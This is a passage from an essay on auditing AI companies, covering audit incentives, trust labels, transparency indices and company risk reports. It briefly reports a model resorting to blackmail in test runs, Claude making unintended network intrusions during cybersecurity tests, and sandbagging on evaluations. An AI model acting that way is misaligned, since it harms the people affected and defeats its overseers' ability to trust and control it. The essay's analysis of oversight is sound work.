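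Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect it. For particulates, a major air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% were above it when re-checked. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were inventing figures that showed compliance without attracting attention. Pollution can change between visits, so a single mismatch proves little, but random changes would not explain why so many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

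Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Highest possible likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7 |

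The last row is calculated from the others, assuming that the re-checks were correct and that auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit. On those assumptions, auditors also passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit under the old rules, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 (1 divided by 0.65). Under the new rules they passed about 14% of such readings, for a ratio of about 7. A pass could therefore raise an outsider's belief that a plant's emissions were within the limit from 50% to at most 61% under the old rules, and to at most 88% under the new ones.

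The improvement came from changes in how the same audit firms reported, rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and found that readings under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The same firm could be strict at one plant and lenient at another, so an outsider who checked only its qualifications or reputation would have missed the difference.

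### What happened to the pollution

The new rules reduced pollution as well as making reports more accurate. About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged a separate survey of emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was also too small to distinguish from chance.

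The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and they were also the most likely to face severe penalties. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in less than 10% of cases where pollution was above the limit but less than 1.5 times it. Plants seem to have cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. By the same logic, even an honest AI audit may change little if nobody who reads it can penalise the company.

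The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average. They also tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

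The reform did not lead more plants to submit an audit. In each year, between 26% and 36% of plants in each group submitted none, even though the state could legally close them for it. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, the plants that did not submit were especially dirty. Honest auditors cannot help when a company never submits a report, so an audit law also needs someone to pursue companies that do not comply.

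### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every plant under the new rules received all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. An unmonitored auditor can keep a higher fee without doing more work, or pass some of it back to the client. Re-checks give an auditor only a weak reason to be honest if plants still choose whom to hire, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. Random assignment does not help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

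There is some evidence about individual parts of the package. When accuracy began to affect auditors' pay at the start of the second year, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules, interrupting a steady decline. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all the auditors in the scheme at once, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump. They also found tentative evidence that, at plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately after one of their clients had recently been re-checked. Nobody has tested the central payment pool alone, so a government that copied only that part would have no direct evidence that it works.

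### From smokestacks to algorithms

The auditor's conflict of interest is the finding that applies most easily to AI companies. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor, and they cite similar problems in finance. In one study of a credit rating agency, an internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. AI companies that hire their own auditors create the same incentive, so some reformers want to change who pays the auditor.

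Raji and colleagues list other problems from earlier audits: auditors who struggle to get access, standards too diffuse to apply, and companies that use confidentiality agreements to hide findings. Gujarat had largely solved these before the trial began. Its rules gave auditors a fixed format and numerical limits, and required them to send the report to a regulator. The trial shows that better incentives can make auditors honest when those conditions hold, but not that incentives would be enough without them.

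The numerical limits matter most for algorithms. The limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and re-checkers measured them with the same technology and standard procedures. Someone re-checking a hiring tool could have one advantage over someone re-checking smoke, because the original records would still be available. A second auditor could recompute the pass rates exactly, although auditors may disagree about which rates to compare.

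Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the retailer, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women can do the job. The tool passes exactly those 100 people. An auditor who compares all applicants reports that 60% of men and 40% of women passed. An auditor who compares only applicants able to do the job reports no gap. Both have measured correctly, so a re-check could not show that either was dishonest. A bonus for matching the re-check would reward auditors only for using the re-checker's definition of fairness. In practice, the second auditor would have to estimate who could do the job, because the retailer never sees rejected applicants at work.

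Frontier models pose a harder problem, because the result of a test for dangerous capabilities depends on the tester's skill and effort. If one team gets a model to give useful help with a biological weapon and another team fails, the first has found something important, but it has not shown that the other team lied, because that team may have been less skilled. Paying testers for agreeing with each other could discourage a good tester from reporting a danger that others were likely to miss.

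Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. The trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, and more firms volunteered than it could use. Few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and each would need time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. A longer assignment would help the auditor learn about the company but would also give the two more time to grow close.

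Unannounced checks may be easier to transfer to AI. Plants in both groups knew when their auditor was coming and could turn on pollution controls for the day. An AI company could prepare a special version of a system for a test. For hiring tools and online platforms, a re-checker could reduce this risk by sampling the live system at random times. This would not work for a model that a developer uses only internally, unless the re-checker had access to the company's computers.

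Even the Gujarat results cover only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if re-checkers began to collude with auditors. An AI scheme would face the same risk, particularly if the re-checkers and auditors came from the same few firms.

### What persuades people about AI

Few members of the public will read an audit report, so some organisations propose to summarise the result in a label. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested one such label, the Digital Trust Label, with 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people in Switzerland, representative of the population by age and gender. A Swiss non-profit foundation developed the label for digital services in general. To earn it, an organisation must pass an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

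Each respondent chose one high-stakes scenario, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes scenario, such as route planning. Respondents rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated the same AI again, assuming it had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose especially sharply in the hiring scenario, from 36 to 64 among the 66 people who chose it.

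The design may have exaggerated the effect. Respondents who rate the same system twice, with only a label added in between, can easily guess that the researchers expect a higher score the second time. The survey had no comparison group that rated the system twice without learning about a label. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so respondents risked nothing by trusting the AI. The foundation behind the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, although Scharowski and colleagues conducted and analysed the study independently.

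Other experiments had less favourable results. In a preregistered study, *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, although trust did increase among participants who trusted the issuing institution. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes the wider evidence on labels as mixed and cites two studies that found no effect, one of them on AI certification. It also describes the possibility that labels increase trust in systems that people doubt, but add nothing once a system seems trustworthy enough. This would fit the larger effect that Scharowski and colleagues found in high-stakes scenarios, where initial trust was lower.

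Labels with several grades may be more informative. In Pfeuffer's experiment, higher grades increased people's trust, their intention to use the product and the price they thought it was worth, but did not change their opinion of the brand. If that result holds for real companies, a good or bad grade might change a product's sales without affecting the developer's wider reputation or the rest of its business.

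People also care about who awards a label. When Scharowski and colleagues asked respondents an open question about who should award one, 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the organisations they certified, an arrangement Gujarat lacked before the trial. But preferences may depend on whom researchers ask and what they show them. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (*Bridging the Communication Gap*, 2025) interviewed people about AI labels and found mixed preferences between self-certification and third-party certification.

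In 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed people and organisations involved in algorithm audits. According to Scharowski and colleagues, respondents thought that AI audits should be mandatory, but 53% wanted this only for high-stakes systems. Auditors stand to gain work from a law requiring audits, so their support is weak evidence that it would be effective. Their willingness to exempt low-stakes systems is more informative because it goes against that interest. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also criticised audits for giving the people affected by algorithms only a minor role.

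The Swiss interviews illustrate what can go wrong without those people. Eleven of the 12 interviewees said that the label's security criteria covered what they had expected, but only two said the same about "fair user interaction". The public and the auditors can therefore understand the same label differently, particularly on fairness, where auditors also disagree with each other.

### Trust and warranted trust

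Scharowski, whose dissertation includes the label study, says the aim is for people to trust and distrust an AI system as much as its actual trustworthiness warrants. More trust is therefore an improvement only if people previously trusted the system too little. Pfeuffer similarly distinguishes perceived from actual trustworthiness, and used invented products to study perception alone.

In the Swiss survey, average trust in the high-stakes scenarios rose by nine points although the systems did not change. Some increase would have been justified if a careful auditor had awarded the label, but much less if the auditor had worked like those under Gujarat's old rules. Respondents could not tell which kind of auditor had awarded the label, so their trust would have risen in either case.

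A label produces warranted trust only if auditors award it mainly to good systems and people respond to it. The Gujarat trial tested the first condition and the label experiments tested the second, but none tested both. A fuller experiment would use AI systems with known failure rates and auditors who differed in strictness. It would measure whether people trusted the better systems more and gave more weight to a pass from a stricter auditor.

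People can also trust a system for something that the label does not cover. The Swiss label does not measure how often an AI system gives correct answers. A hiring tool could protect applicants' data, earn the label, and still be poor at identifying who can do the job. Some interviewees worried that this omission could lead to "blind trust". Only 55% of survey respondents agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

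Misplaced trust may later harm the company. OwnYourAI, a vendor, has summarised *Certified But Imperfect* (2026), an experiment with 644 participants. According to the summary, certification raised trust and made people less vigilant before they used a system, but trust fell more sharply when a certified system proved unreliable than when an uncertified one did. This gives a company some reason to avoid a certificate that its product does not deserve, but only where users can see the failures. An employer may eventually notice that a hiring tool recommends poor candidates, but is unlikely to notice the good ones that the tool rejected.

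Good evidence can also fail to persuade people. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants wanted seals to verify AI systems more than they wanted anything else from a seal, but understood verification seals the least. A strict but unfamiliar auditor may therefore increase public trust less than a lenient, well-known one. Pfeuffer cites survey evidence that people trust AI from universities and research institutions more than AI from private companies, and often assume without good reason that safeguards are already in place.

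This affects which audits companies buy, since a strict auditor is worth paying for only if an audit's audience can tell strict auditors from lenient ones. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. For AI, the audience will probably be regulators, insurers and large customers, who can demand auditors' error rates and refuse to rely on any auditor that cannot supply them.

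## What AI companies report about themselves

Regulators and insurers can refuse to rely on a weak auditor, but most of what they can read about frontier AI comes from the companies that develop it. These companies publish four main kinds of document.

| Document | What it contains | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The dangerous capabilities a company tests for, the level at which it will act, and what it will then do | The wording, and how it changes between versions |
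| System card | Tests, results and safeguards for one model | Results on public tests, once the model is available |
| Risk report | An argument about how much risk the company's models pose | Whether the argument is consistent, but few of the facts behind it |
| Transparency report | Answers to fixed questions about data, computing power, testing and use | Whether the company has answered, and some of the answers |

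Company staff write the frameworks, system cards and risk reports. They also write most transparency reports, although researchers sometimes compile one from public documents when a company does not take part.

A system card usually has the most data. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes at length from the card for Claude Opus 4 in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*. In one test scenario, the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs, and it solved 22 of 39 problems in a public set of hacking challenges. An outsider can repeat the public tests but may get different scores, because Anthropic does not publish all the code and prompts it used. For one test, it added instructions telling the model to make better use of its reasoning.

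System cards normally accompany a release, so a model that a company keeps for its own use may not have one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes such a model, which Anthropic uses heavily for coding and other internal work. The public learned of it from one of Anthropic's risk reports, which cover internal models as well as released ones. Anthropic published its first full risk report in February 2026 and plans a new one every three to six months.

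Anthropic's corrections to its own documents illustrate how little a reader can check. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a system card, which had rated the model's alignment risk "low" while the body rated it "very low", a discrepancy any careful reader could have noticed. In the same list of corrections, Anthropic said it had misdescribed how a test was graded, which only someone with access to the test runs could have known. In another document, Anthropic had overstated its testing of its monitoring system against attack, because the testers had attacked only one key component. Outsiders learned of these last two errors only because Anthropic corrected them.

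### Counting what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on disclosure, giving one point for each satisfactory answer to 100 questions. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 questions concern the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public documents, with some help from AI agents.

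The average score on Stanford CRFM's transparency index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2023 the researchers used only public information, but in 2024 they asked companies for reports, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. This accounts for much of the rise. In 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team updated the questions and made the criteria for several of them stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, and two of these, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14 points. Without those two the average would have been about 46, still 12 points lower than in 2024.

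Changes at individual companies are stronger evidence of a real decline. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. All of them faced the same new questions, so a harder test is unlikely to explain the whole difference between Mistral and Amazon. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but none of them in 2025.

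IBM scored 95, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. This fits the disclosure models, in which a company publishes more if its customers need the documents. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

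Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models. They disclosed more about testing, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

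### How a company earns a point

Question 50 of the index concerns outside testing before release. To earn the point, a company must name the testers and disclose the terms of their work, such as who controls publication, and any payments between the company and the testers. For Claude 4, the researchers collected passages in which Anthropic named Apollo Research, Eleos AI Research, Deloitte, a US nuclear security agency, and the AI institutes of the US and UK governments. They gave Anthropic no point because it had not disclosed the terms.

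Anthropic earned the point for Question 51, on which parties a company contracts to evaluate risks, with largely the same passages. The difference between the two scores is not visible in the total score. It matters because the terms of a test determine how much weight a favourable result deserves.

A developer can also earn the point for question 50 by stating that no outsider has tested its model. Anthropic, which had at least six outside testers, therefore scored lower on this question than a developer that disclosed having none would. At least eight questions work similarly. Under Stanford CRFM's published scoring notes, a developer can earn points by disclosing that it has no outside evaluators, does nothing after training to reduce risks, takes no measures against theft of the model, or sets no risk thresholds.

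These rules make sense for an index of transparency, since customers are better off knowing when a safeguard does not exist. Few companies would admit this anyway. But under these rules, a high score is evidence of openness, and only indirectly of good governance.

Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend heavily on how much work companies put in. Companies with good answers may also be more willing to take part, which could explain some of the gap. Still, a company could gain points by assigning an employee to answer the questions, without changing how it builds or tests its models.

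### Grading promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by then. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers work at the non-profit SaferAI, and one of them had helped to write the standard behind the criteria, so the scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI's view of what a framework should contain.

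All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

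Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion. They take this as evidence that better frameworks are feasible. But a company could reach 54% by copying its competitors' best paragraphs, which is a weakness of scoring documents. The researchers list as a limitation that written commitments may not reflect practice, and they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

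In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored how far each company's public conduct matched its commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

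A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept the commitment. Some of the 11 may protect their models well but not say so, perhaps because a detailed account would help thieves, while others may do very little. The score does not distinguish between them. Companies also publish their own accounts of these commitments. Anthropic (2026) describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its own, a phrase that covers both commitments it has kept and those it has not yet kept.

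The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses expert judgement instead of a checklist. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven academics and campaigners graded nine companies in six areas. They considered 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a survey. The table gives the overall grades from the last two editions and the July 2026 grades in two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers, among other things, plans for keeping very capable AI under control.

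| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | D- | F |

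Every company's grade for information sharing is at least as high as its overall grade, and its grade for existential safety is no higher than its overall grade. Information sharing accounts for ten of the 37 indicators, so companies can improve their overall grade by publishing more. But xAI failed overall despite publishing a safety framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- without publishing one. The Future of Life Institute attributes those two companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation.

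The panel can consider conduct that a checklist would miss, but its reasoning is harder to inspect. Each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. An outsider can therefore trace the point Anthropic lost on question 50 to a particular missing fact, but cannot do the same for its C+.

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Outsiders could see these changes without inside access because the earlier promises were public. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted them as the voluntary system eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. A weakened promise may be a reasonable response to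 new evidence, but Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is if companies publish neither a list of changes nor the reasons for them.

### Late, thin and missing reports

A system card is most useful before people start to rely on a model. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, describing the release as experimental, and published a model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

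A company that publishes a card late may still have tested the model before release and written up the results afterwards. But a card that appears weeks after launch is weaker evidence that the results influenced the decision to release, and by then customers have started using the model without it. Google's and OpenAI's explanations also depend on labels that the companies choose themselves. If an "experimental" model or one below the frontier needs no card, a company can postpone or avoid a report by changing how it describes the product.

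Anthropic has deliberately published some documents after the launch of the model they cover. For example, it planned to release a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 shortly after that model's launch. Some companies have published much less. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework.

A report published on time can still have gaps. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists an appendix titled "[Appendix redacted]". This is better than leaving the appendix out without saying so, since readers at least know something is missing.

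### Why companies say they withhold information

In its answers in the transparency index, Anthropic gives several reasons for withholding information. It cites competition and intellectual property as reasons not to disclose the sources and size of its training data. It keeps some safety tests private because they contain dangerous information, and because a published test could end up in the training data of later models and lose its value. It also questions whether some items matter, saying it was unclear how the number of customers with early access reflected the company's responsibility.

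The concern about dangerous information is convincing for tests on biological weapons. The worry about contaminated tests is also reasonable, but a company could still show the tests to an outsider in confidence. Competition is a plausible reason to hide the recipe for a training dataset, but a much weaker reason to hide whether Deloitte could publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, since a rival would gain little from knowing.

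IBM's score shows that some developers can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM sells mainly to businesses that value documentation and does not compete to build the most capable models, so a frontier developer could lose more by disclosing as much. Comparing close competitors is more informative, because when one discloses something, the others have less excuse for withholding it.

Anthropic says it redacts text from its risk reports if the text might help someone misuse a model, or if it might reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify doing so. Anthropic itself judges whether the benefit is enough. It showed METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, the text redacted from a 2025 pilot report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR (2026) later reviewed one section of the February 2026 risk report.

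### When a company reports against its own interest

Self-reports are most believable when they hurt the company that makes them, because a developer has an obvious reason to invent a good test result and almost none to invent a serious failure. The leading example is Anthropic's risk report, published on 14 August 2026, which covered events up to 15 July.

In that report Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The new rating therefore reflects reduced confidence in those arguments more than a new estimate of the danger.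 Neither rating has a number attached, so outsiders cannot tell how much the risk has grown.

Anthropic made a more specific disclosure about biological weapons. Since May 2025 it had used filters to stop its models from helping people build such weapons, but the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges before Anthropic fixed the problem in April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so no one reviewed the conversations at the time. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers.

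Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen conversations from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This conclusion depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous biology, because staff did not read the millions of conversations it did not flag.

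Anthropic also corrected its February report. It had rated the risk "very low" without considering the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and now says the risk at that time was "low". The February report omitted a gap that was already nine months old, and an outsider who read it closely would have had no way of knowing.

### What candour proves

Anthropic's disclosure is nearly conclusive evidence that the filters were off, because the company had little to gain from making this up. It is also evidence that Anthropic did not control its systems well at the time, since a well-run company would be less likely to leave such a gap open for eleven months. And it is some evidence that Anthropic reports its failures honestly.

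A company's admission of a failure is strong evidence of honesty only if a dishonest company would have been much less likely to publish the same failure. But admissions can also earn praise and trust. If dishonest companies learn this and admit failures almost as readily as honest ones, an admission loses most of its value as evidence. Admissions are therefore most informative when they are rare and harm the company that makes them.

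A disclosure is also more informative when nobody else could have revealed the news. Anthropic could hardly have left out the cybersecurity incidents behind its new misalignment rating, because it had already disclosed them and they had affected real outside systems. In another case in the report, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The disclosure of the filter gap is better evidence of honesty, because the company could probably have kept the full extent of that problem to itself. However, the tip arrived in the month when Anthropic closed the gap, so it may have prompted the gap's discovery.

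None of this shows that the report is complete. A company that found four serious failures could publish only the least damaging and look as candid as a company that found only one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) called the August report a moderately positive sign, assuming that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all. His judgement is reasonable, but outsiders most need to test the assumption behind it.

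Readers do know of one omission, because Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model review part of the draft with access to internal messages, documents and code, and published the resulting criticisms. According to one criticism, Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment, although it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The review took 24 minutes and was not independent, a limitation acknowledged in the review, since Anthropic's own product carried it out, but it gave readers some information about what the redactions conceal.

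A company also cannot disclose what it has not noticed. Anthropic wrote that the filter gap made other, similar problems more likely. In some of 141,006 runs of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude had unintended access to the open internet. Anthropic found the resulting intrusions only in a later review, after similar events at OpenAI. It first reported three intrusions. In a follow-up letter, the office of Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no others. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four.

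The August report also changed one of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people make novel weapons of these kinds. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give significant help to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the real danger better, but a reader who compared only the conclusions of successive reports could miss that the threshold had become harder to meet.

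Outsiders can estimate how much a company leaves out of its reports if they have independent sources of information about its failures, such as victims, journalists or former employees. If these sources uncover ten failures and the company had already reported eight of them, its reports probably include most failures of that kind. If it had reported only two, much is probably missing. The method works poorly for problems that only insiders can see. An outside reviewer with access to the company's records would help most with these. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can request such a review of the risk reports but had not done so for the August report.

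## How outside assurance works and what its reports attest

A company that investigates itself may hide what it finds, and it cannot report what its staff failed to notice. An outside assessor can help with both problems if it has enough access to find faults and enough independence to report them. Accountants have spent the longest working out rules for such assessments, and most proposals for AI borrow from their work.

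### From claim to published report

An auditor starts with a claim that evidence could refute. The retailer with the hiring tool might claim that it tested the tool for bias in every quarter of 2026 and acted on bad results. The auditor also needs criteria that separate a pass from a failure. One criterion might be that the retailer withdraws the tool within ten days if women pass at less than 80% of the rate for men. If the retailer could set that figure at 50%, it could pass an honest audit with a badly skewed tool.

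The two sides then agree on the scope, meaning the systems, offices and dates the conclusion will cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about the part examined and still mislead readers about the whole company, which they call an abstraction error. An auditor might approve a developer's main chatbot without seeing a riskier model that only its staff use. The company might loosen a filter a week after the audit while leaving the model unchanged. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as an agent that carries out many steps using other software.

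Once the scope is settled, the auditor asks for evidence. If the company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The auditor would then treat silence with the scepticism that many players in Jin and colleagues' experiment lacked.

The tests may include reading documents, interviewing staff, recalculating figures and trying to break the system. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, so that nobody can later pick the measure that makes the company look good. They also want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. Auditors can do both if they record each change and the reason for it.

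Before the auditor finalises the report, the company may correct factual errors, and its objections go on record. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, the report sets out its scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. The board receives the full report, but the public may get only a summary, with the auditor's signed statement that the summary is fair. Without that statement, a company could publish only the favourable findings from a mixed report.

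### Limited and reasonable assurance

The international standard ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance that accountants offer on claims outside financial accounts. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and gives an opinion on the claim. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything suggested that the claim was materially wrong. An error is material if it could change the decision of someone relying on the claim.

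For the retailer, the two conclusions might read as follows:

- Reasonable assurance: "In our opinion, the retailer tested its hiring tool for bias in every quarter of 2026, in all material respects."
- Limited assurance: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the retailer did not test its hiring tool for bias in every quarter of 2026."

An auditor who looked at very little could truthfully write a limited assurance conclusion, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean the same thing as a reasonable assurance conclusion.

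How much a clean audit result proves depends heavily on how many records the auditor tests. Suppose the retailer also promised to check every week that the vendor had not altered the tool, but skipped four of the 52 checks. An auditor who examines the records for five randomly chosen weeks has a 66% chance of missing all four gaps. An auditor who examines 25 weeks has about a 6% chance. The likelihood ratio of a clean result, comparing a retailer that did every check with one that skipped four, is therefore about 1.5 with five weeks and about 15 with 25.

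Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public thinks an audit rules out fraud but auditors take on a more limited task.

### Outputs, internals and records

The conclusions an auditor can draw about an AI company depend on the kind of access the company grants. An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can show that it does something dangerous, but a failure to provoke the behaviour may only mean that the auditor prompted the model poorly. Developers can make this black-box access more useful by offering versions with the safeguards switched off, so that the auditor can estimate how much harm the model could do if someone defeated them.

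With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights and internal activity, or train it further. This helps detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Grey-box access gives the auditor only some of the internals.

Auditors can use company records to learn things that they cannot learn from a model's weights, such as whether a manager ignored a warning about the model. These records include incident reports, minutes, decision logs and accounts of how the company used its computing power, and staff interviews can fill gaps in them. Auditors would still need other evidence of what the model can do, even if the minutes were perfect. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models still had only the same access as any customer in December 2025.

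### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 cover

Companies that want to show customers evidence of AI governance usually turn to existing certificates. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. To meet them, a company must have policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

Companies get certificates from certification bodies, not from the standards organisations. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or ANAB in the United States, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. Firms without accreditation can also sell certificates, so a buyer needs to look for the accreditation mark. The auditors first review the company's documents, then check a sample of records, staff and sites to see whether people follow the documented procedures.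 A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and no limit on dangerous capabilities. The company chooses its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept. A retailer could in principle record that its hiring tool may overlook good applicants with disabilities, judge the risk tolerable, and keep its certificate. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) classes the standard among guidance that organisations use mainly to govern themselves.

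Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Four months later, an eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons filters began. The gap does not contradict the certificate, because the standard does not require auditors to confirm that every filter is running.

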